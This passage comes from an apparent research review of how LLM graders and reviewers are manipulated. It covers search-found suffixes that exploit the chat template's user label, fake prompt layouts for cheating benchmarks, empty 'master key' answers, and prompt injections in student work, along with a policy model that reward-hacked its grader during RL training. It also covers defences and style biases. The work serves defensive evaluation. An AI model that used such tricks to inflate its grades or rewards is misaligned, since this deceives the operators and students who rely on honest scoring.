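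Their program started from 20 random tokens and replaced one at a time. Because it had access to the whole model, it could estimate how each possible replacement would change v · x and test only the promising ones. The researchers ran it for 1,000 rounds from each of ten starting points, then took the three best suffixes and deleted tokens that contributed little.

The suffixes raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores even on essay questions and grading prompts not used in the search. The best suffix also raised scores from larger Llama models, Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, though it tended to work less well on the larger model in a family. It most consistently helped essays that already scored fairly high, and it sometimes lowered the scores of weak ones.

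### The word that made the suffixes work

All three suffixes contained the same ordinary word near the beginning, the one that labels the user's turn in the model's chat template (the fixed layout that separates the speakers in a conversation). When the researchers deleted it, the gain on Gemini 1.5 Flash fell sharply.

They suspect that the label works like the fake user turn that Collu and colleagues later wrote by hand. During fine-tuning, the later stage of training on example conversations, the label always comes before the user's words, so models learn to respond to it. The rest of each suffix was garbled but contained words of praise. Replacing these with their opposites lowered the scores, so the search had in effect found a prompt injection.

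Yamamura and Ganguli tested the explanation by fine-tuning the same base model twice on about two million conversations. One version kept the ordinary word in its template, and the other replaced it with a new token that occurred nowhere else. The suffixes raised scores far less on the second version. Because nothing else differed, this is good evidence for the explanation. It is weaker evidence that replacing the word fixes the problem, because the program had found these suffixes on a model trained with the ordinary word. A new search on the modified model might find others, but the researchers left that search for future work.

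An operator using a finished model can't make this repair, because it changes how the developer trains the model. Rewording the grading prompt doesn't change the chat template.

### One answer to every question

A trigger phrase is normally added to a real text, but some graders give high marks to the phrase alone. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question. They entered it in three benchmarks that rank language models by having GPT-4 grade their answers.

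The researchers first tried persuasive texts, such as claims that the answer met every criterion. These won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each answer with one from GPT-4. A text that imitated the layout of the grading prompt did far better. It appeared to end the space for the answer, then presented a made-up question with two empty answers, which GPT-4 apparently compared instead of the real ones. GPT-4 tended to choose the first of two equal answers, and the researchers had arranged the labels so that this choice counted as a win for the null model. They designed the text to work whether it appeared first or second, so running each pair in both orders did not stop it.

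They then added a prefix found by random search, which makes small changes to a string and keeps those that raise the score. The search requires only the grader's responses, not the model itself. They assumed the benchmark questions were secret, so they searched on other, public questions, using ten for AlpacaEval.

| Benchmark | Grading | Best verified model, October 2024 | Fixed text | Fixed text with prefix |
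|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | pairwise | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | pairwise | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | pointwise | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

AlpacaEval's designers had added an adjustment for length to stop long answers from winning, and it helped the null model because the model's text was short. Without the adjustment, the null model's win rate was 76.9%.

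These wins weaken the case for pairwise grading, which resisted Raina and colleagues' phrases. Those phrases had to make one text look better than another, whereas Zheng and colleagues' text replaced the comparison altogether. The imitation alone hardly worked on Llama 3 graders, with win rates of 2.9% for the smaller model and 0.4% for the larger. Zheng and colleagues suspect, as Keuper did, that models that follow instructions less well are harder to manipulate. A longer random search raised both win rates to about 95%.

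The imitation depends on the layout of the grading prompt, which these benchmarks publish, but keeping the exact wording secret may not be enough to prevent it. The researchers had ChatGPT write four new versions of the AlpacaEval prompt and used only those to search for text that would win. With the smaller Llama 3 as grader, the resulting text still won 92.1% of comparisons under the original prompt. A filter for improbable text did not reliably catch the GPT-4 version either.

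### Blank solutions that graders accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that graders often fail to reject empty answers even when they have the correct answer to compare them with. The graders received a question, the correct answer and a submitted solution, and had to decide whether the solution's final answer was correct. The standard prompt included an instruction to reject anything unclear or incomplete.

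The researchers submitted ten "master keys" that contained no answer: a blank space, single punctuation marks, and stock openings that announce a solution. They tested each on five sets of questions, covering general knowledge and mathematics from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. The table shows how often graders accepted the master keys.

| Grader | Average acceptance | Highest for one key on one set |
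|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 counterexamples added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Good agreement with people again did not prevent these failures. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human verdicts on ordinary answers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A test on ordinary answers doesn't measure how the grader treats an answer consisting of a single colon, because such answers rarely appear in it.

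Results from one subject may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on a set covering many subjects and 28.2% on the olympiad problems, while GPT-4o accepted 10.4% and 3.6%. A list of forbidden openings would not solve the problem, because the researchers found new keys by looking for phrases with similar meanings.

### Why a grader might accept nothing

One proposed explanation is that the grader solves the problem itself, compares its own answer with the reference, and accepts the submission when the two match, without checking that the submission contains an answer. A stock opening would encourage this because solutions usually begin that way.

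If so, a grader that can't see the question should make the mistake less often. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the reference and the submission, Qwen2.5 72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on school arithmetic, from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder school mathematics, and from 54.0% to 0% on olympiad problems.

Another of their tests supports this. They asked graders to reason step by step before answering and took the majority verdict of five runs, which operators often do to improve accuracy. For Qwen2.5 7B, the acceptance rate on school arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. On olympiad problems, which such a small model can rarely solve, the rate hardly changed, from 3.9% to 4.2%. This is what one would expect if the reasoning gave the model a chance to solve the easy problems.

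But the explanation doesn't account for all of the results. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, removing the question only reduced Qwen2.5 72B's rate from 62.3% to 50.1%. Llama 3 8B accepted 82.0% of the empty answers to olympiad problems, though it is unlikely to have solved those problems. Some graders may tend to accept any submission that contains nothing to object to.

Removing the question is an easy precaution when the reference answer is a number or formula. It is less suitable for open questions, because a grader may need the question to judge whether two differently worded answers agree.

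### When the grader supplies training rewards

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident while training a language model with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes a solution, a grader compares it with the reference, and the solution earns a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The training program then adjusts the model to make rewarded solutions more likely.

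If the model occasionally writes an opening line and stops, and the grader accepts it, the next training update makes such responses more likely. The model then produces more of them, and each one the grader accepts increases that likelihood further. In the failed run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model ended up writing little except openings that the grader, Qwen2.5 72B, rewarded.

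Training is a search for high-scoring text, so it found a trigger phrase even though nobody intended to manipulate the grader. Al Masoud and colleagues consider master keys particularly dangerous in this setting. A model trained on false rewards may lose the ability that the training was supposed to improve, which is worse than a student gaining one undeserved mark for a blank solution. The reward stays high while this happens, so someone training a model also needs to read some of the responses or track their length.

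### Training the grader on counterexamples

To repair the grader, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restated the task without answering it. They labelled all these sentences incorrect, added them to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the combined set. They checked that none of the ten master keys was among the new examples.

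The repaired grader accepted 0.1% of the empty answers, and its agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers was 0.90. The counterexamples account for only part of the improvement. Training on the original 160,000 answers had already reduced the acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, although the trained graders also used a different prompt. The counterexamples helped most on the open-ended reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

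Training a model to grade does not always protect it from these tricks. General-Verifier, another model built to check answers, accepted one of the stock openings 87.0% of the time on olympiad problems. The repair covers a narrow range of tricks because all the counterexamples were openings. The researchers recommend further study of phrases that usually come near the end of a solution, such as those announcing a check of the result.

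### Short answers, and attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested trigger phrases on seven open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that were marking short answers. Each model saw the question, a reference solution and the student's answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared a 20-token suffix found by automated search with a plain sentence that asked the model to play a game and pretend the answer was correct.

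Across five sets of questions, the average attack success rate was 15–28% for the suffix and 38–49% for the sentence. The gap was much larger for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which gave the intended mark in at least 98% of cases with the sentence but in no more than 14% with the suffix. A grader that resists one kind of attack may therefore be highly vulnerable to another.

These rates also overstate what a student could achieve, because the researchers put the text at the end of the grading prompt, where students can't write. In a separate test on questions from China's national university entrance exam, the sentence succeeded 49% of the time in that position, but only 15–30% of the time when it was next to the student's answer. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) extends this kind of testing to graders of student programs, where students can also put such text in comments and variable names.

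Li, Zhou and colleagues also wanted to measure how well an attack stays unnoticed. A teacher might check a grader by comparing a sample of its marks with the correct ones. If an attack turns some wrong answers into correct ones and about as many correct answers into wrong ones, overall accuracy stays the same and the check finds nothing. Their camouflage attack score combines the success rate with the change in accuracy. With the settings they chose, it simplifies to

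CAS = √ASR / (π√(r(1 − r))),

where ASR is the attack success rate and r is the grader's accuracy after the attack divided by its accuracy before, capped at 0.99. For an attack that succeeds 25% of the time and leaves accuracy unchanged, r is 0.99 and the score is 0.5 / (3.14 × 0.0995) = 1.60. If accuracy falls by a tenth, r is 0.9 and the score drops to 0.53.

The searched suffix had a higher average score than the plain sentence on all five sets of questions, despite its lower success rate. However, the score makes sense only for attacks that leave more than half of the grader's accuracy intact. Because r(1 − r) is the same for 0.9 and 0.1, an attack that destroys nine tenths of the accuracy gets the same score as one that destroys a tenth.

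It also assumes that the teacher checks only accuracy, but anyone who reads the answer will see a string of nonsense or a request to pretend. To cancel out the errors, the attacker must control many students' answers and get some correct ones marked wrong. A student who only wants a better mark has little need to do this, because changing a single answer would hardly affect the accuracy of a whole class's marks.

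## Filters, protective prompts and the choice of grader

Comparing a PDF's stored text with the rendered page reveals hidden instructions, but not a visible trigger phrase or request. To defend against these, an operator can filter suspicious documents, change the grader's prompt or choose a different grader. Many of these defences come from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse.

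### Filtering out improbable text

Automated search often produces strings that no person would write. A program can detect them by measuring perplexity, a number that rises as a text becomes less predictable to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8, roughly as if the model had three equally likely choices at each step. If each token had a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be 10,000. The filter blocks any text above a threshold.

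A short phrase can have little effect on the perplexity of a long document. Suppose an essay has 500 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and the student adds ten tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. The perplexity of the whole text rises only to 22.6. Windowed perplexity avoids this problem by measuring short stretches of text separately, so a window that contains only the added phrase has a perplexity of 10,000.

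*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both filters on jailbreaks that used a suffix found by search. The filters caught nearly all of them, but the simple filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one 9%. The researchers then changed the search to favour predictable text. Almost all the new suffixes passed the simple filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and lowering perplexity further made the attack ineffective. They concluded that evading the filter could be difficult.

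*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) overturned that conclusion. It used the simple task of stopping a model from writing the word "purple", and a search adapted to the filter found attacks with lower perplexity than natural prompts.

The filter needs little extra computation, because a model computes these probabilities anyway. However, Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which are common in scientific papers. It also says the filter will probably work only on attacks that people can't interpret, so an instruction in ordinary English would probably get past it.

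### Asking another model to inspect the text

A guard model checks each submission for attacks before the grader reads it. It can detect instructions written in fluent English, but it adds a model call for each submission.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested several defences in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*. They collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions and added three kinds of attack: handwritten commands, commands that another model had refined using the grader's scores, and a long series of invented examples in which answers received full marks regardless of quality. Without a defence, the attacks raised the score in 56.9% of cases on average across five graders. Both kinds of command mostly failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the invented examples raised its scores in 20% to 72% of cases, depending on the dataset.

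The table shows the share of attacks that the two best guards detected.

| Guard | Handwritten commands | Refined commands | Invented examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 93.9% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Guard | 95.8% | 6.5% | 3.3% |

OSS-Guard would have looked slightly better in a test with only handwritten commands. PIGuard also raised few false alarms. At least 98.5% of the answers it flagged contained an attack, though attacks were far more common in this test than they would be in most classes.

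With PIGuard in place, the invented examples still raised 15% to 23% of scores, depending on the grader. This estimate assumes that every flagged answer gets the mark it would have received without the attack, which requires someone to remove the added text or mark the answer by hand.

Li, Filippov and colleagues also used a guard to check the grader's explanation for signs that it had followed an injected instruction. This check works only if the explanation contains such signs, which was rare for newer models in the Wharton study.

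### Changing what the grader reads

Several defences need no second model. The operator can put delimiters around the submission, tell the grader to ignore instructions inside it, or repeat the grading instructions after it (the "sandwich" defence). All three rely on the grader to treat the submission as data.

In tests by Li, Filippov and colleagues, warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1% and made handwritten commands and invented examples less successful. Handwritten commands still raised 54% of GPT-5-mini's scores and 95% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

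The position of the warning may matter. The researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in Qwen3-4B. A warning before the student's answer reduced attention to the injected command by 54.5%, while two warnings after the answer reduced it by 28% and 32%. An early warning can affect how the model reads the command, whereas a late one has to correct that reading afterwards. But this result comes from one small model, and less attention to a command does not necessarily mean a fairer score.

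Re-tokenisation changes the submission by splitting common words, which a model normally receives as single tokens, into smaller pieces. A trigger phrase found by automated search depends on an exact sequence of tokens, so splitting them can stop it from working. However, the grader also receives the honest part of the document in this unfamiliar form. Paraphrasing the submission with another model can also disable a trigger phrase, but the grader would then be marking the paraphraser's writing.

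A more thorough approach is to train the model to keep instructions and data apart. StruQ, a method by Chen and colleagues, reserves special markers for the two parts of the prompt and removes any copies of those markers from the data. It then trains the model on examples where the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. This requires access to the model's weights, so an operator who rents a closed model can't do it. The training also targets commands, but an author can raise a text's score without using one.

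### RobustJudge's comparison of eight defences

Li and colleagues built the RobustJudge testing framework for *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. It covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models on eight tasks: translating text, summarising text, translating code, summarising code, writing code, logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. For each item, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and people checked that it had the intended faults. The researchers then used the attacks to try to raise that answer's score or make the grader prefer it to a good reference answer.

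Li and colleagues compared the defences only on translation. In the table, "honest grading kept" is the share of honest texts that a filter accepted or, for the other defences, how well they preserved honest scores. "Combined risk" is the average of attack success and the loss in honest grading. The researchers did not report an undefended row, but its values follow from their figures.

| Defence | Attack success | Honest grading kept | Combined risk |
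|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% | 29.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Windowed perplexity | 21.7% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Plain LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% | 43.6% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | 33.9% |
| Sandwich | 63.8% | 92.2% | 35.8% |
| Warning instruction | 61.8% | 93.0% | 34.4% |
| StruQ, format only | 59.8% | 84.1% | 37.9% |

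No defence has the best robustness, the best performance on honest text and the lowest overhead. Re-tokenisation blocked the most attacks but preserved less than a third of the grader's performance on honest text. A fluent command should remain readable after its words are split, so some of the protection may come from the grader understanding all text less well. Delimiters, the sandwich prompt and the warning added almost no overhead but didn't reduce attack success.

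The StruQ result comes from a version that used the special format without the training, so it is weak evidence of how well the trained method works. That version reduced attack success by 6.5 percentage points from a separate baseline of 66.3%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the plain LLM detector, an ordinary model asked to spot attacks, offers the best balance. It has the lowest combined risk of the eight, but using no defence scores about the same. Combined risk gives equal weight to stopping attacks and protecting honest authors, which rarely matches an operator's situation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students add an attack. At the rates in the table, the detector would cut successful attacks from about 12 to 5 and wrongly block about 327 honest students. Blocking that many would be unacceptable, but the detector could help choose which texts a person should read.

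The share of honest texts the detector accepted also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across the six translation directions. PIGuard raised far fewer false alarms on student answers, which suggests that a specialised guard can do better, but the two studies used different texts and attacks.

### Attacks and tasks

RobustJudge uses two main measures for pointwise grading. The improved score difference rate (iSDR) is the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the change in content quality. The attack success rate is the share of texts for which this difference is above zero by any amount.

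This makes the success rate easy to misread. Suppose a poor translation scores 3 out of 10 before and after an attack, but the added text lowers its automatic quality rating from 0.45 to 0.43. The change in score minus the change in quality rating is 0 − (−0.02) = 0.02, so the attack counts as a success even though the score did not change.

Eight of the 15 attacks use fixed recipes, such as a direct command, a false claim that the task is complete, invented reasoning in the attacker's favour, or an empty answer. The other seven search for effective text. An attack that combined several of the fixed recipes was the most effective on translation, on every measure and for all four graders tested. Its success rate was 94.6% in pointwise grading and 51.1% in pairwise grading, where the graders performed at about chance level. The methods that searched for a phrase token by token had negative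 average iSDRs, though they might have done better with a larger computing budget.

The task made a large difference. Averaged over three attacks and four graders, the pairwise failure rate was:

- 74.0% for summaries of code
- 69.6% for summaries of text
- 61.7% for writing code
- 44.9% for translating code
- 35.3% for translating text
- 28.3% to 30.9% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge

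Graders are harder to persuade when a question has a definite answer. But these rates include mistakes that the grader would have made anyway, and choosing the better of two summaries may be a harder task. The averages also combine graders with very different results. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 6.8% of cases and Mistral-7B in 60.0%.

In a small test with one grader, OpenChat 3.5, the manipulated answer came first less often when the grader chose among more candidates. The largest drop was between two and three candidates.

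### The prompt template

Operators often copy a published grading prompt without testing it against attacks. Li and colleagues compared three such prompts, then made their own by changing one component at a time and keeping the version that best resisted one attack, a false claim that the task is complete. The table shows pairwise failure rates on translation under this attack.

| Grader | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
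|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

Arena-Hard was the best template for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so the best template depends on the model. The optimised prompt has the grader write its own translation first, compare both candidates with it, and explain its preference before stating it. Arena-Hard includes these steps too, so they don't guarantee protection.

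Li and colleagues' template was much better than the others for Qwen and Mistral, but it was the worst of the four templates for OpenChat, the model they had used to develop it. This contradicts their claim that it consistently outperforms the others. All four graders are small models from 2023 and 2024. The practical lesson for newer models is to test the exact combination of prompt and grader, and to retest after changing either.

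### The choice of model

The researchers also ran seven attacks on ten graders in pointwise grading. These five results show how the ranking depends on the measure.

| Grader | Average attack success | Average iSDR |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-13B | 62.3% | 0.170 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | below 0.118 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 76.7% | 0.246 |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.118 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.1% | 0.256 |

Attacks succeeded least often against JudgeLM-13B, a model trained specifically for grading, while GPT-4o had the lowest iSDR. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded more often than attacks on JudgeLM-13B, but their average effect was smaller, at just over one point on a ten-point scale. An operator who awards exact marks may care most about the size of the change. An operator who uses a pass mark needs to know how many texts cross it, which neither the success rate nor the average change measures.

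Training a model to grade did not consistently protect it. Attacks succeeded at almost the same average rate against specialised and general-purpose graders, about 75.5%, but moved the specialised graders' scores about twice as far. Models built for reasoning were not consistently more resistant either. One attack on gpt-oss-120B, which told it to ignore the earlier context, succeeded 99.7% of the time with an iSDR of 0.86.

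### A test of a commercial grader

Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge and its Plus version score answers for accuracy, fluency and other qualities. Li and colleagues could not see the models, prompts or defences behind them. They applied several of their attacks to one flawed answer, but the scores hardly changed. A search guided by the scores produced no stable gain either.

They then added long, repetitive and irrelevant text to the flawed answer, leaving the answer itself unchanged. The overall score from PAI-Judge varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 as the length changed. The Plus version's score fell to about 1 at some lengths and reached about 8 at another.

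Only one answer was tested, so it is unclear how common the problem is. A length limit and a repetition check would be sensible precautions.

### Attackers who know the defence

RobustJudge's attackers didn't adapt to the defences, which the paper lists as a limitation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences often look stronger than they are when tested only on a fixed set of known attacks. In the "purple" experiments, a protective prompt stopped 86.3% of suffixes found without it, but almost none of those found once the search had adapted to it.

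*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defensive set-ups for models that had to keep secrets. The set-ups faced more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked throughout was ordinary program code that checked each response for the secret before releasing it.

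A grading operator can't easily copy that solution. The program can be written to recognize the secret, but a score alone isn't enough to determine whether the text deserved it. Code can still reject a score that falls outside the scale or comes without an explanation.

Adaptation also takes many attempts. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, used an evolutionary search that kept the best of 50 candidates and varied them over 20 rounds, for 1,000 queries per attack. The search rewarded similarity to the original text as well as success, so it favoured changes that were harder to notice. Up to 73.8% of attacks shifted the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. A student with one submission would have to practise on another model, but up to 62.6% of the attacks transferred between open models in the tests. Limiting resubmissions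 and withholding exact scores therefore make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

### Panels of several graders

An operator can also have several models grade each text and combine their results. If seven graders were each fooled 30% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would be fooled only 12.6% of the time, but if that 30% rose to 70%, a majority would be fooled 87.4% of the time.

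An earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), found that committees of different models reduced attack success by 20 to 47 percentage points. Maloyan reports a larger reduction, from 73.8% for Gemma-3-4B alone to 19.3% for a committee of seven. But Gemma was the most vulnerable open model tested, so switching to a single stronger grader would also have helped.

Graders are not independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human answers as the standard. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The effective number of independent votes is

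k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation. For nine graders, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. These were honest texts, so the figures do not measure resistance to attack, but a manipulation that works on one model may well work on others that share its weaknesses.

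One fooled grader also has much less influence if the operator takes the median of the scores instead of the average. If three graders give 4, 5 and 10, the average is 6.3 and the median is 5. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) extends this idea to graders that score several qualities at once. It uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the graders' sets of scores, which tolerates corruption in just under half of the panel. However, the paper tested artificially corrupted scores, and no median helps when the same text fools most of the graders.

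Panel members should also grade without seeing one another's verdicts. In *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026), graders of images and text readily accepted invented verdicts attributed to other members. The paper's proposed defence discards any quoted verdict that conflicts with the votes the other members cast independently.

### Why fluent rewriting gets through

Suppose a student asks a language model to make a weak essay sound more authoritative, without adding any commands or strange phrases. The perplexity filter finds nothing, because language models tend to write predictable text. It is more likely to flag an honest essay with equations or unusual phrasing. A guard detects instructions, and the student's essay contains none. Delimiters and training that separates instructions from data don't help either, since the grader already treats the essay as data.

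Re-tokenisation might disrupt the grader's response to the new wording, but it would also disrupt the grader's reading of the argument. A panel of graders helps only if its members disagree about the style, and models trained on similar human preferences may all reward it. These defences all check whether a text looks abnormal or contains a command, not whether its content improved along with its score.

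## Style, length and confident wording

A visible, grammatical change of style can raise a score even when the content stays the same, because a grader trained on people's choices can learn to reward style itself. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines this bias formally. Let x be a text and T(x) a version with different wording but the same facts and logic. An unbiased grader satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

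which means that both versions get the same score on average.

Comparing papers by different authors can't establish whether a grader meets this condition. If the best researchers happen to write long sentences, even a grader that ignores sentence length would give higher scores to papers with long sentences. If experts' scores rise just as steeply with sentence length, the quality of the research probably explains the pattern. Rewriting each paper in two styles is more conclusive, because the research is then the same in both versions.

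### Complex abstracts and ChatGPT scores

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared ChatGPT with experts on 99,277 journal articles from the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021. In this national assessment, experts score the work of UK universities from 1 to 4. Three ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract, following the experts' instructions, and the researchers averaged the results. They left out the shortest tenth of abstracts in each field, many of which came from letters or were incomplete.

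Their main measure of complexity was the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and two syllables per word has a grade level of 15.8. Lengthening its sentences to 30 words raises this to 19.7.

The REF had destroyed the experts' scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article the average score of its department. For 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields, they also had individual scores, which Thelwall had assigned himself as estimates of the REF score. These are the rank correlations with grade level in that smaller sample:

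| Field | ChatGPT's scores | Thelwall's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 |
| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 |
| Biological sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 |

ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with grade level in 23 of the 34 REF fields and fell in one. The departmental averages rose in nine and fell in six. Length was less consistently related to ChatGPT's scores. Longer abstracts scored higher in 22 fields, including history (0.218), but lower in seven, including clinical medicine (−0.311).

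The gap between ChatGPT and the experts is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A departmental average hides differences between articles, and in the journal-accepted version of *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that averaging may explain part of the gap in some fields. Scores given by one person also contain more random error than an average of many ChatGPT runs, which weakens correlations. Suppose Thelwall's scores were as inconsistent as those of the ACL Rolling Review reviewers, which correlated at only 0.264 with one another. Random error alone would then reduce a correlation of 0.329 to 0.329 × √0.264 = 0.17, which is most of the drop to the 0.124 in clinical medicine.

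Kousha and Thelwall suggest telling the model to ignore style, or using a model trained only on academic texts. They doubt that operators should deduct marks for complex language, because this would interfere with the evaluation and people might not agree to it. Their results also suggest that a single penalty would not suit every field, since complex abstracts tended to get higher expert scores in some fields and lower scores in others.

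In a follow-up, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), the same researchers searched nearly the same set of articles for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty, such as "a novel approach". The 17.5% of abstracts with such a phrase scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-point scale, depending on the group of fields. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 points for originality but only 0.002 for rigour. The data don't show whether ChatGPT accepted the authors' claims without being able to check them or the articles were in fact more original.

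### Rewriting the same paper

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested the effect of style directly. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, with 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper, changing one aspect of its style at a time, once in each direction. Five models then rated the originals and the new versions from 1 to 10. The average changes from the original ratings were:

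| Aspect and the two directions | First direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable comparisons: more or less emphasis | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty: assertive or cautious | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Scope of the claims: broad or narrow | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Contributions: signposted or part of the narrative | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical language: formal or plain | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and sentences: complex or simple | +0.02 | +0.01 |

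Complex vocabulary and sentences had almost no effect. The correlation Kousha and Thelwall found in abstracts may therefore have come mostly from other differences between the articles, although their models were older and were given only abstracts.

The table also shows why a test should change the style in both directions. Rewriting in formal technical language raised the score by 0.14 points, but rewriting in plain language raised it too, by 0.03. The difference, 0.11, is a better estimate of the effect of formality than 0.14 because it excludes the effect of rewriting itself.

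Emphasising favourable comparisons had the largest effect, changing the chance of a weak-accept rating by 13 percentage points on average. Part of this effect may reflect changes in content, because the rewriting models could revise tables, captions and the interpretation of results. They had instructions to preserve the meaning, but the automatic checks covered only items such as citations, equations and code. A stricter reviewing prompt lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make them less sensitive to style.

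In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) focused on confidence and checked the content more closely. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. Hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", limit the author's commitment to a claim, while boosters, such as "clearly", strengthen it. Six models reviewed both versions, and the researchers counted a rating above 4.5 out of 10 as acceptance.

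| Reviewing model | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

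In the remaining cases, both versions got the same rating. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rated papers so generously that style almost never changed their decisions. Gemini's decisions changed often in both directions, largely because its ratings vary a lot across repeated reviews of the same text. Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed best with human reviewers, but it also had the most lopsided preference for confident wording.

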